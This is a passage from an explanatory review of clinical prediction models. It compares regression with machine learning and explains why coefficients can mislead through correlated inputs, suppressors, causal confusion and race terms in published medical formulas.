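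| Outcome | Regression or other traditional models | Machine learning | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 0.75 | 0.76 | Three-quarters of the studies had a high risk of bias |
| High blood pressure, 2022 analysis | 0.75 | 0.76 | Extreme differences between studies |
| High blood pressure, 2024 analysis | 0.78 | 0.82 | Extreme differences between studies |
| Leak after stomach cancer surgery | 0.775 | 0.846 | Four models against two, from different studies |
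| No recovery after stroke treatment | 0.83 | 0.81 | Machine learning ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 |

Machine learning is ahead in four of the five rows, usually by very little. The largest gap comes from the weakest comparison, because the two groups of models predicted leaks in different patients, and some groups of patients are easier to rank than others. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* reports better predictions from machine learning for every type of cancer except cervical, but many of the studies it covers did not consistently compare their models with conventional ones.

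Small studies that find no difference need just as much caution. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* reports an AUC of 0.881 for regression and 0.885 for boosted trees in 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. With so few patients, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.031 or more. Its results are a reason to prefer the simpler model for now, but do not show the two are equally good.

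A larger study suggests that badly chosen weights can reduce accuracy more than the linear form does. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, examined a points score that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use to judge whether a patient is likely to fall. Nobody had fitted its points to data. The original score had an AUC of 0.86 in about 34,000 admissions. Fitting new weights to the same 18 items raised it to 0.90, and boosted trees reached 0.93. Adding 22 facts from the patients' records raised the AUCs of the reweighted score and the boosted trees by only 0.01 each. At a threshold that caught 95% of high-risk patients, the reweighted score with the extra facts wrongly flagged 33% of low-risk patients, compared with 46% for the original.

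Falls occurred in fewer than 1% of admissions, so the researchers defined high risk mainly by how many special precautions the nurses had taken. The AUCs therefore do not measure how well the models predicted falls. A model could score well by predicting which patients the nurses took more precautions with, and boosted trees may simply have predicted this more accurately.

### Sample size, tuning and calibration

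Flexible methods usually need more data. Hu cites a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many outcome events per input as regression to perform stably. If a regression with ten inputs needs 100 deaths and 10% of patients die, it needs 1,000 patients, while a random forest might need 20,000. The median study in the 2019 review had only 1,250 patients and eight events per input, so the review's findings mostly apply to small datasets. Hu cites another review in which 73% of regressions also had less data than the recommended minimum.

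Training on more patients does not always help, though. Cooper and colleagues trained their neural network on samples of different sizes and found that its error rate hardly improved beyond about 3,000 patients, probably because it had already learned most of the predictive information in its inputs.

Comparisons depend partly on how developers choose a flexible method's settings, such as the number of trees or how heavily to penalise large weights. Developers may underrate the method if they keep the default settings, and will overrate it if they pick the settings that work best on the test patients. At least half the studies in the 2019 review did not make clear how the settings of the most common methods were chosen.

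Calibration is the biggest gap in the evidence, since 79% of those studies did not address it. When few patients have the outcome, some developers deliberately discard patients without it until the two groups are about equal in size. This damages calibration because the model learns that the outcome is far more common than it is. Christodoulou and colleagues call this practice unacceptable for predicting clinical risk. Newer methods have not removed the calibration problem. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by testing neural networks already trained on many other tables of data on simulated patients, whose true risks the researchers know.

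### Why many models fit equally well

Rudin explains the small accuracy gaps on tabular data by arguing that many models predict almost equally well, and that a simple one is probably among them. This argument depends on features that clinical data usually have.

One is that inputs overlap. Blood urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail. If the two measurements, put on the same scale, are nearly equal in most patients, these three sums will give nearly the same risks:

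- 0.8 × urea
- 0.8 × creatinine
- 0.4 × urea + 0.4 × creatinine

A developer can drop one measurement from a linear model, or change its weight considerably, and lose almost no accuracy if the other weights can compensate.

Small changes to the weights also add little error near the best fit. A model's average error is lowest there, and for small changes the extra error grows roughly with the square of the change, so moving a weight half as far adds about a quarter as much error. Developers can therefore usually round weights without losing much accuracy.

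The other feature is noise, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can use those records to tell them apart. Once a model has captured the main trends, such as the higher risk of older and sicker patients, a more complex one may add little. Christodoulou and colleagues contrast this with handwriting recognition, where the image nearly always contains enough information to identify the letter, so a flexible method can improve accuracy much more.

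The pneumonia models used between 6 and 46 inputs. One of them, a logistic regression with nine inputs and ten fitted numbers, had error rates within a percentage point of those of a neural network with about 600 weights.

Models that are equally accurate overall can still disagree about individuals. Cooper and colleagues compared five of their models when each labelled 60% of patients as survivors. Between them, the models mislabelled 144 patients who died. Of these, 33 were mislabelled by all five models and 58 by only one. Choosing the most readable of several equally accurate models may not reduce average accuracy, but it changes which patients the hospital misjudges.

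### Images, free text and long records

A linear model on its own cannot match a neural network's accuracy when the raw data are images. It would need a weight for every pixel, so the same tumour would be scored with different weights if the patient moved slightly. A neural network can learn to detect the same shape anywhere in the picture. Free text causes a similar problem. A linear model that counts words might raise a patient's estimated risk because her notes contain the word "bleeding", even if the full phrase is "no sign of bleeding". Hu generally doubts the benefits of complex models but accepts that machine learning is clearly better for images and text.

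Many models may fit an image dataset equally well, but all of them have to recognise shapes, which a short sum of pixels cannot do. A linear model is useful for images only after someone has turned them into meaningful inputs. In the breast-mass model described earlier, for example, the inputs are scores for the appearance of cells.

A linear model can handle the diagnosis and prescription codes that make up most of a long health record, but a neural network can also use their order and timing. In *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, the statistician Frank Harrell compares two models that predict death. A logistic regression based on age, sex and routine blood tests had an AUC of 0.87. A deep network with 13,654 candidate inputs from health records reached 0.93, but when it predicted a risk of 20%, the true risk was below 10%.

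Harrell concludes that the network's poor calibration outweighs its better ranking. That seems too harsh, because developers can often correct inflated risks afterwards without changing the ranking, whereas no such correction will improve a poor ranking. The two AUCs are not comparable anyway, since the models predicted death over different periods in different groups of patients.

Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, compared how well a regression, a random forest and a neural network predicted emergency admission to hospital within a year. All three used the family-doctor records of the same 570,125 patients in Britain aged 65 or over. The regression was a LASSO, which shrinks many weights to exactly zero. The LASSO and the random forest received lists of conditions and medicines,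 along with facts such as age. The neural network received the full sequence of events and the time between them.

| Measure | LASSO regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in cross-validation | 0.705 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| AUC on 63,347 other patients | 0.733 | 0.710 | 0.702 |
| Calibration slope (1 is ideal) | 0.817 | 0.759 | 0.391 |
| Average calibration error (0 is ideal) | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

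Aslam and colleagues recommend the regression, but their results are mixed. Regression came last in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains models on four-fifths of the data and tests them on the rest, but first on the final test patients. Its AUC was 0.028 higher on the final test, a far larger change than it had shown between rounds of cross-validation. The researchers gave extra weight to admitted patients when they fitted the regression and the forest for the final test, which might explain part of the change. The results are stronger evidence that the sequence of events gave the network no large advantage than that regression is better.

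The two measures of calibration also rank the models differently. A slope below 1 means that a model's predictions are too extreme. If each model is accurate when it predicts a risk of 20%, the slopes in the table imply that a prediction of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 44% for the regression and about 30% for the network. Yet the network has the smallest average error, probably because most patients have risks close to the average, where a poor slope causes little error. Doctors would mostly use such a model to find the patients at highest risk, so the slope matters more than the average error.

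Aslam and colleagues limit their negative result to this kind of network. They did not test transformers, the design behind Delphi-2M, which need more computing power. They also suggest that the risk of admission depends mainly on which illnesses and medicines a patient has, and less on the order in which they appeared. Order may matter more for other outcomes, or in intensive care, where staff record measurements much more often. The regression kept 548 non-zero weights, which specialists could audit but a doctor could not use at the bedside.

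For language models that predict outcomes directly, the TRIAGE results described earlier give no reason to assume an advantage over simpler methods.

### Language models that help to build small models

A language model can also do the reading and leave the prediction to a small linear model. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, describe a system called HACHI that builds logistic regressions from clinical notes. Every input is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. The system works in four steps:

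1. A language model picks out key phrases from each patient's notes, and a statistical program finds the phrases most closely associated with the outcome.
2. The language model uses those phrases and its own medical knowledge to propose questions.
3. It answers each question for every patient by reading the notes.
4. The program tries each new question in place of an existing one, refits the regression, and keeps the best replacement if it improves the AUC on patients set aside for the purpose.

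The system repeats the last three steps until it has compared every question with alternatives. Clinicians and data scientists then review the result, change the instructions and run the system again. In the two projects that Feng and colleagues describe, three or four rounds were enough, and each review took an hour or two.

The first project's final model predicted brain injury in children who had hit their heads, using questions about loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. Its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for PECARN, the rule that American emergency departments commonly use to decide which children need a CT scan. A regression built from known risk factors supplied by a medical search tool reached 0.85. In the second project, a model with ten questions predicted kidney injury after surgery with an AUC of 0.73, against about 0.65 for an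 existing score. On patients from a later period, the figures were 0.76 and 0.67.

PECARN compares better with the new model than the AUCs suggest. Its designers wanted to miss almost no injuries, and the researchers had to reconstruct its inputs from notes. At the reported threshold, the new model caught 91% of injuries and PECARN caught 94%. The new model would have sent 19% of uninjured children for a scan, compared with 44% for PECARN, but doctors may not accept more missed brain injuries in return. The researchers also started with equal numbers of injured and uninjured children, so someone would have to adjust the intercept before using the model's probabilities in an ordinary emergency department.

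The first version of the model had an even higher AUC of 0.92, but that figure was inflated. One of the model's questions asked about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually learn about from the scan, and many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. After the team removed the patients whose notes revealed the answer, the same model had an AUC of 0.88.

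Feng and colleagues also tried nonlinear models in both projects, which did no better than the regressions. Five yes-or-no questions have only 32 possible sets of answers and leave no curves to fit, so a complex model has little advantage. The gains came from choosing better questions. A large network given the full text of each note might still predict better, but a doctor can answer these five questions while examining the child, without a language model.

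## What a coefficient does and does not tell a clinician

A doctor who can answer a model's five questions can also read its five weights and compare them with what she knows about the disease. She will usually check whether each weight has the expected sign and whether the most important inputs have the largest weights. She would suspect a fault if confusion had a negative weight, and would be reassured if all the weights had the signs she expected.

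The weights describe the model's arithmetic exactly, but to use them as evidence about patients, a doctor has to assume that each weight reflects how its own input relates to the outcome, that the developers entered the input in a suitable form, and that she knows which sign to expect. The usual reading of a linear model also assumes that its inputs are statistically independent of one another, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, but medical inputs seldom are.

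### Overlapping inputs

A weight gives the change in log-odds when one input rises by one unit and all the others stay the same. Some inputs rarely change alone. Blood urea and creatinine, the two kidney tests described earlier, rise together, so a model can divide a weight of 0.8 between them in many ways with little effect on its predictions. One way is 1.2 × urea − 0.4 × creatinine. For a patient who is two units above average on both tests, they still add 1.6 to the log-odds, but the negative weight makes high creatinine look protective.

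Chance alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose the true weights of the two tests are both 0.4. If the tests were uncorrelated, the dataset would be large enough to estimate each weight with a standard error of 0.1. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2. One of the two estimated weights will then be negative in roughly one dataset in five.

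Other reversals persist however much data the developers collect. Suppose they want to predict how ill patients will be in a year from the number of diagnoses and the number of medicines each patient has now. Future illness has a correlation of 0.5 with diagnoses and 0.3 with medicines, and the two counts have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. If everything is in standard deviations, linear regression gives these weights:

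diagnoses: (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.72

medicines: (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.28

Patients on more medicines do worse overall, but among patients with the same number of diagnoses, those on more medicines do better, perhaps because their doctors treat them more thoroughly. A doctor who expects the weight on number of medicines to be positive is probably thinking of all patients, whereas the weight measures the difference between patients with the same number of diagnoses. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, argue for readable models but acknowledge that correlated inputs give many linear models coefficients whose signs experts dispute.

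Overlap can also make an important factor look trivial. If five tests of kidney function share a total weight of 0.8 equally, each gets 0.16, and a reader may conclude that the kidneys hardly matter. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes the same mistake in research on social class. Each coefficient represents only what is unique to one measure, so readers may assume that what the measures have in common has no effect.

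### Inputs that cancel noise

An input can earn a large weight without having any relation to the disease. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case from brain recording. One sensor picks up the brain signal mixed with interference from the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat:

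x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who reads these weights as a map of brain activity will wrongly conclude that both sensors detect the signal, and a surgeon who relied on that map might cut in the wrong place.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a clinical example in which a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. Suppose the normal level is 10 in women and 14 in men, the disease raises the marker by 3, and the disease is equally common in both sexes.

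| Patient | Marker | Marker, minus 4 if male |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 10 | 10 |
| Ill woman | 13 | 13 |
| Healthy man | 14 | 10 |
| Ill man | 17 | 13 |

The corrected score separates ill patients from healthy ones perfectly, whereas any cut-off on the marker alone misclassifies at least a quarter of patients if the four groups are equal in size. The average score is the same for both sexes, but a clinician who sees a weight of −4 on being male could reasonably think that the model treats men as protected, and reject it. Deleting the term to treat men and women alike would do the opposite, because healthy men would then look sicker than ill women. Race terms in medical formulas need similar care.

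In another example from the 2013 paper, an input with almost no correlation with the outcome (0.04) gets twice the weight of one with a correlation of 0.83. Using both inputs raises the correlation to 0.92. The first input's weight is larger partly because that input varies over a much narrower range. If both inputs were measured in standard deviations, its weight would be a little under half that of the second, which is still far from zero.

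Post-hoc explanations have the same weakness. Haufe and colleagues (2024) list SHAP and LIME among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables, so replacing a regression with a neural network explained by these methods does not avoid the problem.

As a remedy for linear models, Wilming and colleagues discuss calculating how each input varies with the model's output instead of reading its weight. In the example above, the result for sex would be zero because the model's average output is the same for men and women. This separates inputs that carry information about the outcome from those that only remove irrelevant variation from other inputs.

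But an input can also matter when it is uncorrelated with the outcome. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses a classic example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. Patients of one sex are more likely to die (56% against 40%) and more likely to be treated. Once a regression includes sex, the treatment gets a small protective weight. If sex is the only relevant difference between the groups, the treatment saves lives even though its correlation with death is zero. The blood-marker model had the same statistical pattern, but there the weight on sex only corrected a baseline. A clinician needs to know how the data arose to tell the two cases apart.

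### Weights and causes

Doctors expect a coefficient to be positive or negative mostly because of their beliefs about causes. For example, they expect smoking to have a positive coefficient because it damages arteries. But a model can predict risk from associations alone, so its coefficients can differ from the causal effects.

A coefficient may leave out part of a cause's effect if the model also includes a step between the cause and the outcome. Suppose ten extra kilograms of body weight add 0.1 to the log-odds of a heart attack directly, and also raise blood pressure by 5 units, with each unit adding another 0.04. The total effect is about 0.3. In a model that includes blood pressure, the coefficient for ten kilograms of body weight is only 0.1, because it compares people with the same blood pressure. A reader could wrongly conclude that losing weight hardly matters.

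*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this mistake after the table in which medical papers often list all the adjusted estimates from one model. Its example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age. If smoking makes infection more likely, the coefficient on HIV represents its total effect, but the coefficient on smoking leaves out any harm that smoking does through HIV, even though the two appear side by side and look comparable.

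An unmeasured factor can distort some coefficients in a model and leave others intact. Suppose an unrecorded factor leads people to smoke and also causes strokes. Adjusting for smoking still gives a sound estimate of HIV's effect on stroke, but the smoking coefficient includes the effect of the unrecorded factor. The age coefficient is biased too, because people of different ages who smoke the same amount will tend to differ on that factor. A developer cannot fix every coefficient at once by choosing the inputs carefully because, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains, one model applies the same adjustments to every variable, though different variables may need different ones.

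The errors can be large. Vowels (2021), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, simulated 5,000 cases in which raising one input by 1 raised the outcome by 2. The estimate depended on what else was in the regression:

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficient (true effect: 2) |
|---|---|
| The input alone | 1.28 |
| The input and a step between it and the outcome | −0.94 |
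| All eight inputs | −0.01 |
| The input and one chosen to remove the confounding | 2.00 |

Adding inputs never worsens a linear regression's fit to its training data, so a developer who cared only about prediction would probably use all eight inputs. The regression would then give almost no weight to an input with a strong effect, and collecting more cases would not reveal this.

Coefficients can be less misleading in real data. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* examined premature birth in 2,963,888 California births. The estimate for a previous premature birth rose by 10% when the researchers fitted a model designed to measure its total effect. The estimate for alcohol abuse fell by 23% after they adjusted for drug abuse, and the one for the mother's education barely changed. A clinician who checked only the signs would have read them correctly here, but the study covers just three inputs,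 and its developers had chosen them with causes in mind.

The way patients are selected can distort a weight more severely. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 100 have diabetes and 100 have a broken hip, with no link between the two, so 10 have both. A hospital admits everyone with either condition. Of the 100 inpatients with a broken hip, 10 have diabetes, while all 90 of the other inpatients do. A model trained on these inpatients to detect diabetes would give a broken hip a large negative weight. That weight would be correct for these inpatients, even though a broken hip does not protect against diabetes. Treatment can distort a weight just as much, as it did for asthma in the pneumonia data.

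A prediction can still be accurate despite these problems. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises those studying one treatment not to report the other coefficients, because they have no causal meaning. A hospital using a risk model needs every coefficient to calculate the risk, but it can't interpret them as causes.

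### Units, codes and penalties

The size of a coefficient depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with medicine. Measuring age in decades instead of years multiplies its coefficient by ten. Standardising the inputs makes their coefficients easier to compare, but the coefficients then depend on who is in the dataset. Age will look less important among patients aged 60 to 70 than among all adults, even if each extra year is equally dangerous in both groups.

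Coding can also change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a model uses people who have never smoked as the comparison group, and its coefficients are 0.4 for former smokers and 0.9 for current smokers. If the developer makes current smokers the comparison group instead, the coefficients become −0.5 for former smokers and −0.9 for people who have never smoked. The intercept rises by 0.9 to compensate, so each patient's predicted risk is unchanged.

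Many developers also use regularisation, which penalises large weights during fitting so that the model does not follow chance patterns too closely. The LASSO penalises the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Ridge regression penalises the total of their squares. For the two kidney tests, the penalties are:

| Weight on urea | Weight on creatinine | LASSO penalty | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
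| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.60 |

When two tests, such as urea and creatinine, carry much the same information, ridge and LASSO penalties both discourage a model from giving one a negative weight to offset a larger positive weight on the other. Regularisation therefore makes it less likely that a coefficient's sign is reversed by chance. Ridge regression favours splitting the weight between the tests. The LASSO penalty is the same whether one test carries all the weight or the two share it, so chance variation in the data can decide which test the model drops. A reader may then wonder why the model leaves out creatinine, when the reason is that urea already supplies much the same information.

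The penalties depend on units too. The LASSO penalty for a weight of 0.05 per year of age is a tenth of the penalty for the equivalent weight of 0.5 per decade, so a developer who does not standardise the inputs first may keep or drop age for no medical reason. Ustun and Rudin add that the LASSO is guaranteed to find the right small set of inputs only under conditions that real data rarely meet.

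Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, compared a LASSO regression with boosted trees and a neural network on data from Australian hospitals. When predicting which children would return to hospital within 30 days, the other methods' most influential inputs included two that senior health administrators had named in advance, but the regression's did not. One of the regression's top five inputs was the square of another of the five. This ranking is weak evidence of a fault in the regression. In the study's other dataset, on patients who deteriorate on the ward, the clinical adviser thought comparing exact ranks was uninformative, because vital signs depend on one another and different sets of them can describe the same decline.

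### Straight lines through curved relations

A linear model gives each measurement a straight line unless the developer specifies otherwise. If the true relation is curved, another input may get a weight for making up the difference. Suppose the log-odds of death are flat until age 60 and then rise by 1 per decade, and that retirement has no effect. A developer fits a straight line for age together with an input for being retired, using equal numbers of patients at five ages:

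| Age | Retired | True log-odds, relative to age 40 | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | 0 | −0.2 |
| 50 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | No | 0 | 0.2 |
| 70 | Yes | 1 | 1.4 |
| 80 | Yes | 2 | 1.6 |

The best fit gives age a weight of 0.2 per decade and retirement a weight of 1. Retiring early would immediately multiply a healthy 58-year-old's estimated odds of death by 2.7, and the model understates the risk at 80. Both signs still look sensible, since retired people are often frailer, so the model would pass a plausibility check.

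Following an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, Vowels made the relation between one input and the outcome increasingly curved and included a second input that had no effect on the outcome. The irrelevant input's weight in a logistic regression grew with the curvature, while its contribution in boosted trees, measured with SHAP, stayed near zero. When the relation was close to a straight line, however, the regression predicted slightly better than the trees. In a large dataset, an irrelevant input unrelated to the other inputs would have a weight near zero, so the problem arises mainly when inputs are correlated.

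### Wrong verdicts and failed repairs

Comparing the signs of coefficients with medical knowledge can therefore lead to two opposite mistakes. A committee could reject the blood-marker model for its weight on sex, though it classifies every patient correctly, and approve the retirement model, though it is wrong about the oldest patients. Wrongly approving a model is more dangerous because nobody investigates further. The first version of the brain-injury model described earlier included a question about whether a child had bleeding in the brain. Any doctor would expect a positive weight on that question, but the problem was when the answer had been entered in the notes, which no weight could show.

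Finding a real fault does not guarantee a successful repair. Suppose a model gives diabetes a weight of −0.5 because the hospital watches diabetic patients closely, and gives raised blood glucose a weight of zero. The developers delete diabetes and refit the model. If 90% of patients with raised glucose have diabetes, compared with 10% of the others, glucose will pick up most of the pattern:

new weight on glucose ≈ −0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.4

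After the diabetes input is deleted, a diabetic patient with raised glucose still gets four-fifths of the unwanted reduction in predicted risk, and readers no longer have a diabetes weight to alert them. Caruana's advice to edit a suspect weight by hand instead of deleting the input avoids most of this problem, provided nobody refits the model afterwards.

Haufe and colleagues note that removing a suppressor makes predictions less accurate, even though a suppressor by itself carries no information about the disease. A drop in accuracy after deleting an input therefore does not show that the input was informative about the disease.

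### Sign constraints, short models and curves

Ustun and Rudin's method lets developers fix the sign of each coefficient in advance, so that a risk factor can have only a positive weight or none. They cite a warning that people find a statement easier to understand when they already believe it. "Rhinoceroses can fly" is clear, but nobody would accept it, and users may likewise reject a model whose signs contradict what they know.

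How much a sign constraint harms a model depends on why the sign was odd. In the example with diagnoses and medicines, forbidding a negative weight sets the weight on medicines to zero and lowers the weight on diagnoses from 0.72 to 0.5. The model then explains 25% of the variation instead of 28%, which might be acceptable if doctors will use it. In the blood-marker example, forbidding a negative weight on being male would misclassify at least a quarter of the patients. In the diabetes example, constraining only the weight on diabetes would shift the pattern to the weight on glucose, just as deleting diabetes did.

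If the developers forced every coefficient's sign to agree with medical opinion, finding that agreement in a plausibility check is no longer evidence that the data are sound. A reader needs to know which signs the developers imposed and, ideally, what the model looked like before.

Another reply is to keep the model short. Ustun and Rudin cite the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind. They used their method to build a tailored tool for diagnosing sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Haufe and colleagues accept that fewer inputs leave fewer weights to investigate. But the blood-marker model has only two inputs and its weights are still misleading, and a shorter model leaves out more factors whose effects the remaining weights may absorb.

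GAMs handle curvature well. In the retirement example, a curve for age could stay flat until 60 and then climb, leaving nothing for retirement to explain. They do not solve the other problems. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that GAMs also assign importance to suppressors, and extend the correction for linear models to address this. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several ways different sets of curves can produce the same predictions, and urges caution about calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. For example, if two inputs rise and fall together, part of one curve can move into the other without changing anyone's predicted risk, just as weight can move between urea and creatinine.

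### Reading weights alongside the data

Readers should interpret a model's weights alongside a data dictionary and a description of the study. The dictionary lists what each input means, its units and codes, and ideally when staff record it. The study description covers which patients are in the data and how doctors treated them. These documents could reveal that the hospital admitted everyone with a broken hip, or that "1" stands for female. Haufe and colleagues argue that even simple linear models have no single correct reading without knowledge of the causes behind their training data. Doctors often don't know those causes, but partial knowledge can still rule out some explanations.

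To learn about a cause, developers need a separate model from the risk model, which can keep whichever inputs predict best. *Reflection on modern methods* uses the example of chemotherapy and blood clots. Researchers draw a diagram of the assumed causes, use it to choose the inputs, and interpret only the coefficient on chemotherapy. To study another cause, they generally have to fit another model.

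A doctor can draw some conclusions from the weights of a linear risk model without making causal assumptions. She can tell which facts the calculation uses, which it ignores, and how far each one can move the estimate. If pregnancy is not an input, nothing in the formula represents it directly. If low blood pressure has a weight of 0.9, entering it by mistake will multiply the patient's estimated odds by about 2.5. The doctor can also spot some gross errors. If nearly every weight has the wrong sign, for instance, someone has probably coded survival as death.

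An unexpected sign on a single coefficient shows only that something needs investigating. The cause may be an error in the data, the effect of treatment, a correlated input or a useful correction for noise, and the coefficient looks the same in each case. To find out which, the developers have to check the patients' records, see how the coefficient changes when they add or remove related inputs, and ask staff how those patients came to be in the data.

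## What developers and outsiders have found by reading the weights

Race has prompted more investigation of this kind than any other input. Many American clinical formulas have adjusted their results for the patient's race, and where developers had published the weights, outsiders could see how large the adjustment was and ask what justified it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists 13 examples, for conditions from heart failure to osteoporosis.

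### Race terms in published formulas

Doctors use the level of creatinine in the blood, which rises as the kidneys fail, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The 2009 equation that most American laboratories came to use multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and an older equation multiplied it by 1.210. These equations estimate kidney function rather than risk, but on a logarithmic scale they are weighted sums like the other models described here.

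Take a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, which is about three times the upper limit of normal. The estimates below are in millilitres filtered per minute, adjusted for body size:

| Equation | Estimate if he is not Black | Estimate if he is Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with a race term | 18 | 21 |
| 2021, without one | 19 | 19 |

In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 mL/min. Under the 2009 equation, a Black man with the same blood test result as a white man had to become sicker before his waiting time could start.

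The developers included the term because Black people in their data had higher creatinine on average. Some researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, but later analyses cast doubt on that explanation. Defenders of the term warned that removing it could lead doctors to diagnose and treat kidney disease in Black patients who did not have it. Vyas and colleagues replied that Black Americans already had higher rates of kidney failure, and that as long as the cause of the creatinine difference was uncertain, doctors should prefer the practice more likely to reduce inequality.

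The race term in the 2009 equation lasted 12 years. Some hospitals dropped it earlier, after their own clinicians objected, and in 2021 a task force of two national kidney organisations recommended a refitted equation without it. Compared with direct measurements, the old equation somewhat overestimated kidney function in Black patients, while the new one somewhat underestimates it in Black patients and overestimates it in everyone else. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the race term. Hospitals could identify the affected patients from old blood tests because the size of the adjustment was public.

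A calculator from 2007 estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a caesarean. It subtracted 0.671 from the log-odds of success if she was Black and 0.680 if she was Hispanic. Each subtraction was about three-quarters the size of the 0.888 it added for a previous vaginal birth. The subtraction for Black women lowered an estimate of 70% to 54%. Vyas and colleagues asked what a doctor should do for a Black woman from the Dominican Republic, who might count as both Black and Hispanic. Subtracting both terms would lower the 70% estimate to 38%, and no guideline covered the case.

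They also pointed out that marital status and insurance type had predicted success in the same study, but the developers left both out of the calculator. A low estimate might discourage a doctor from offering a vaginal birth, which usually means a faster recovery and fewer surgical complications. The developers released a version without race or ethnicity in 2021.

The American Heart Association followed in 2023 with PREVENT, a set of equations for the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. The 2013 equations it was meant to replace had separate coefficients for Black and white adults. PREVENT has no race term and adds kidney function as an input. For Americans aged 40 to 75, it gives ten-year risks of heart attack and stroke that are about half as large on average, so many fewer people reach the old threshold for a statin. Removing race explains little of that fall. The developers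 used newer records from millions of people, and the 2013 equations had already overestimated risk in several outside tests. Readers could see the race terms in the 2013 coefficients, but they needed outcome data to find that the predicted risks were generally too high.

### What reading added to the dispute over race

The developers had not hidden these terms, and a doctor who has to enter a patient's race knows that the formula uses it. The published weight showed how much race counted, but outsiders can often learn this without seeing a weight. Vyas and colleagues report that the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator put a low-risk white patient's risk of death from bypass surgery at 0.492%. Changing the race to Black raised the figure by nearly a fifth, to 0.586%. Anyone can make this comparison by changing one entry, and it would work equally well on a neural network.

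Judging whether a term belongs in a model takes evidence that the coefficients don't contain. Vyas and colleagues accept that the developers followed "a defensible empirical logic" when they ran a regression, found that race was associated with the outcome, and kept it. But a regression will give race a weight whenever outcomes differ between groups for reasons that the other inputs miss, which might be biology, poorer care or the effects of discrimination. Vyas and colleagues think genetic differences are very unlikely to justify such adjustments, because genes vary more within racial groups than between them. They ask developers to show that the evidence for a race term is robust, that a plausible cause explains the association, and that using the term would reduce inequality.

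The STONE score estimates the chance that pain in the side comes from a kidney stone. It gave 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, as many as for blood in the urine, and its developers offered no explanation. People could see this term in the points table and had reason to doubt it. Other researchers then tested the score on new patients and found that race did not predict stones, which showed that the term was wrong.

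### Faults in the curves of additive models

A table with one weight per input cannot show most of the faults that researchers have found in GAMs. In the pneumonia data described earlier, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Staff had entered 0 when the rate was normal or nobody had measured it, so the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this from the strange shape of the heart rate curve. A logistic regression with a single term for heart rate would have fitted a straight line. Its weight would probably have been positive, because very fast heart rates are dangerous, and a doctor checking the signs of the weights would have seen nothing wrong.

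The curves also showed how large some known faults were. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a history of asthma lowered the odds of death in these data by 20%, and a history of chest pain lowered them by more than 30%. The original team had missed the chest pain pattern, which was larger than the famous asthma pattern that stopped them from using a neural network.

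Other faults appear where doctors change treatment at a memorable number. The same study fitted GAMs to three sets of intensive-care records that one Boston hospital had collected over several decades. Normal blood sodium is 135 to 145 units. In all three datasets, the risk of death rose as expected between 145 and 150, but then fell, so that patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave noticeably more water and electrolytes from 150 upwards, which probably explains the fall. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to treat first would repeat the asthma mistake by ranking severely ill patients below moderately ill ones.

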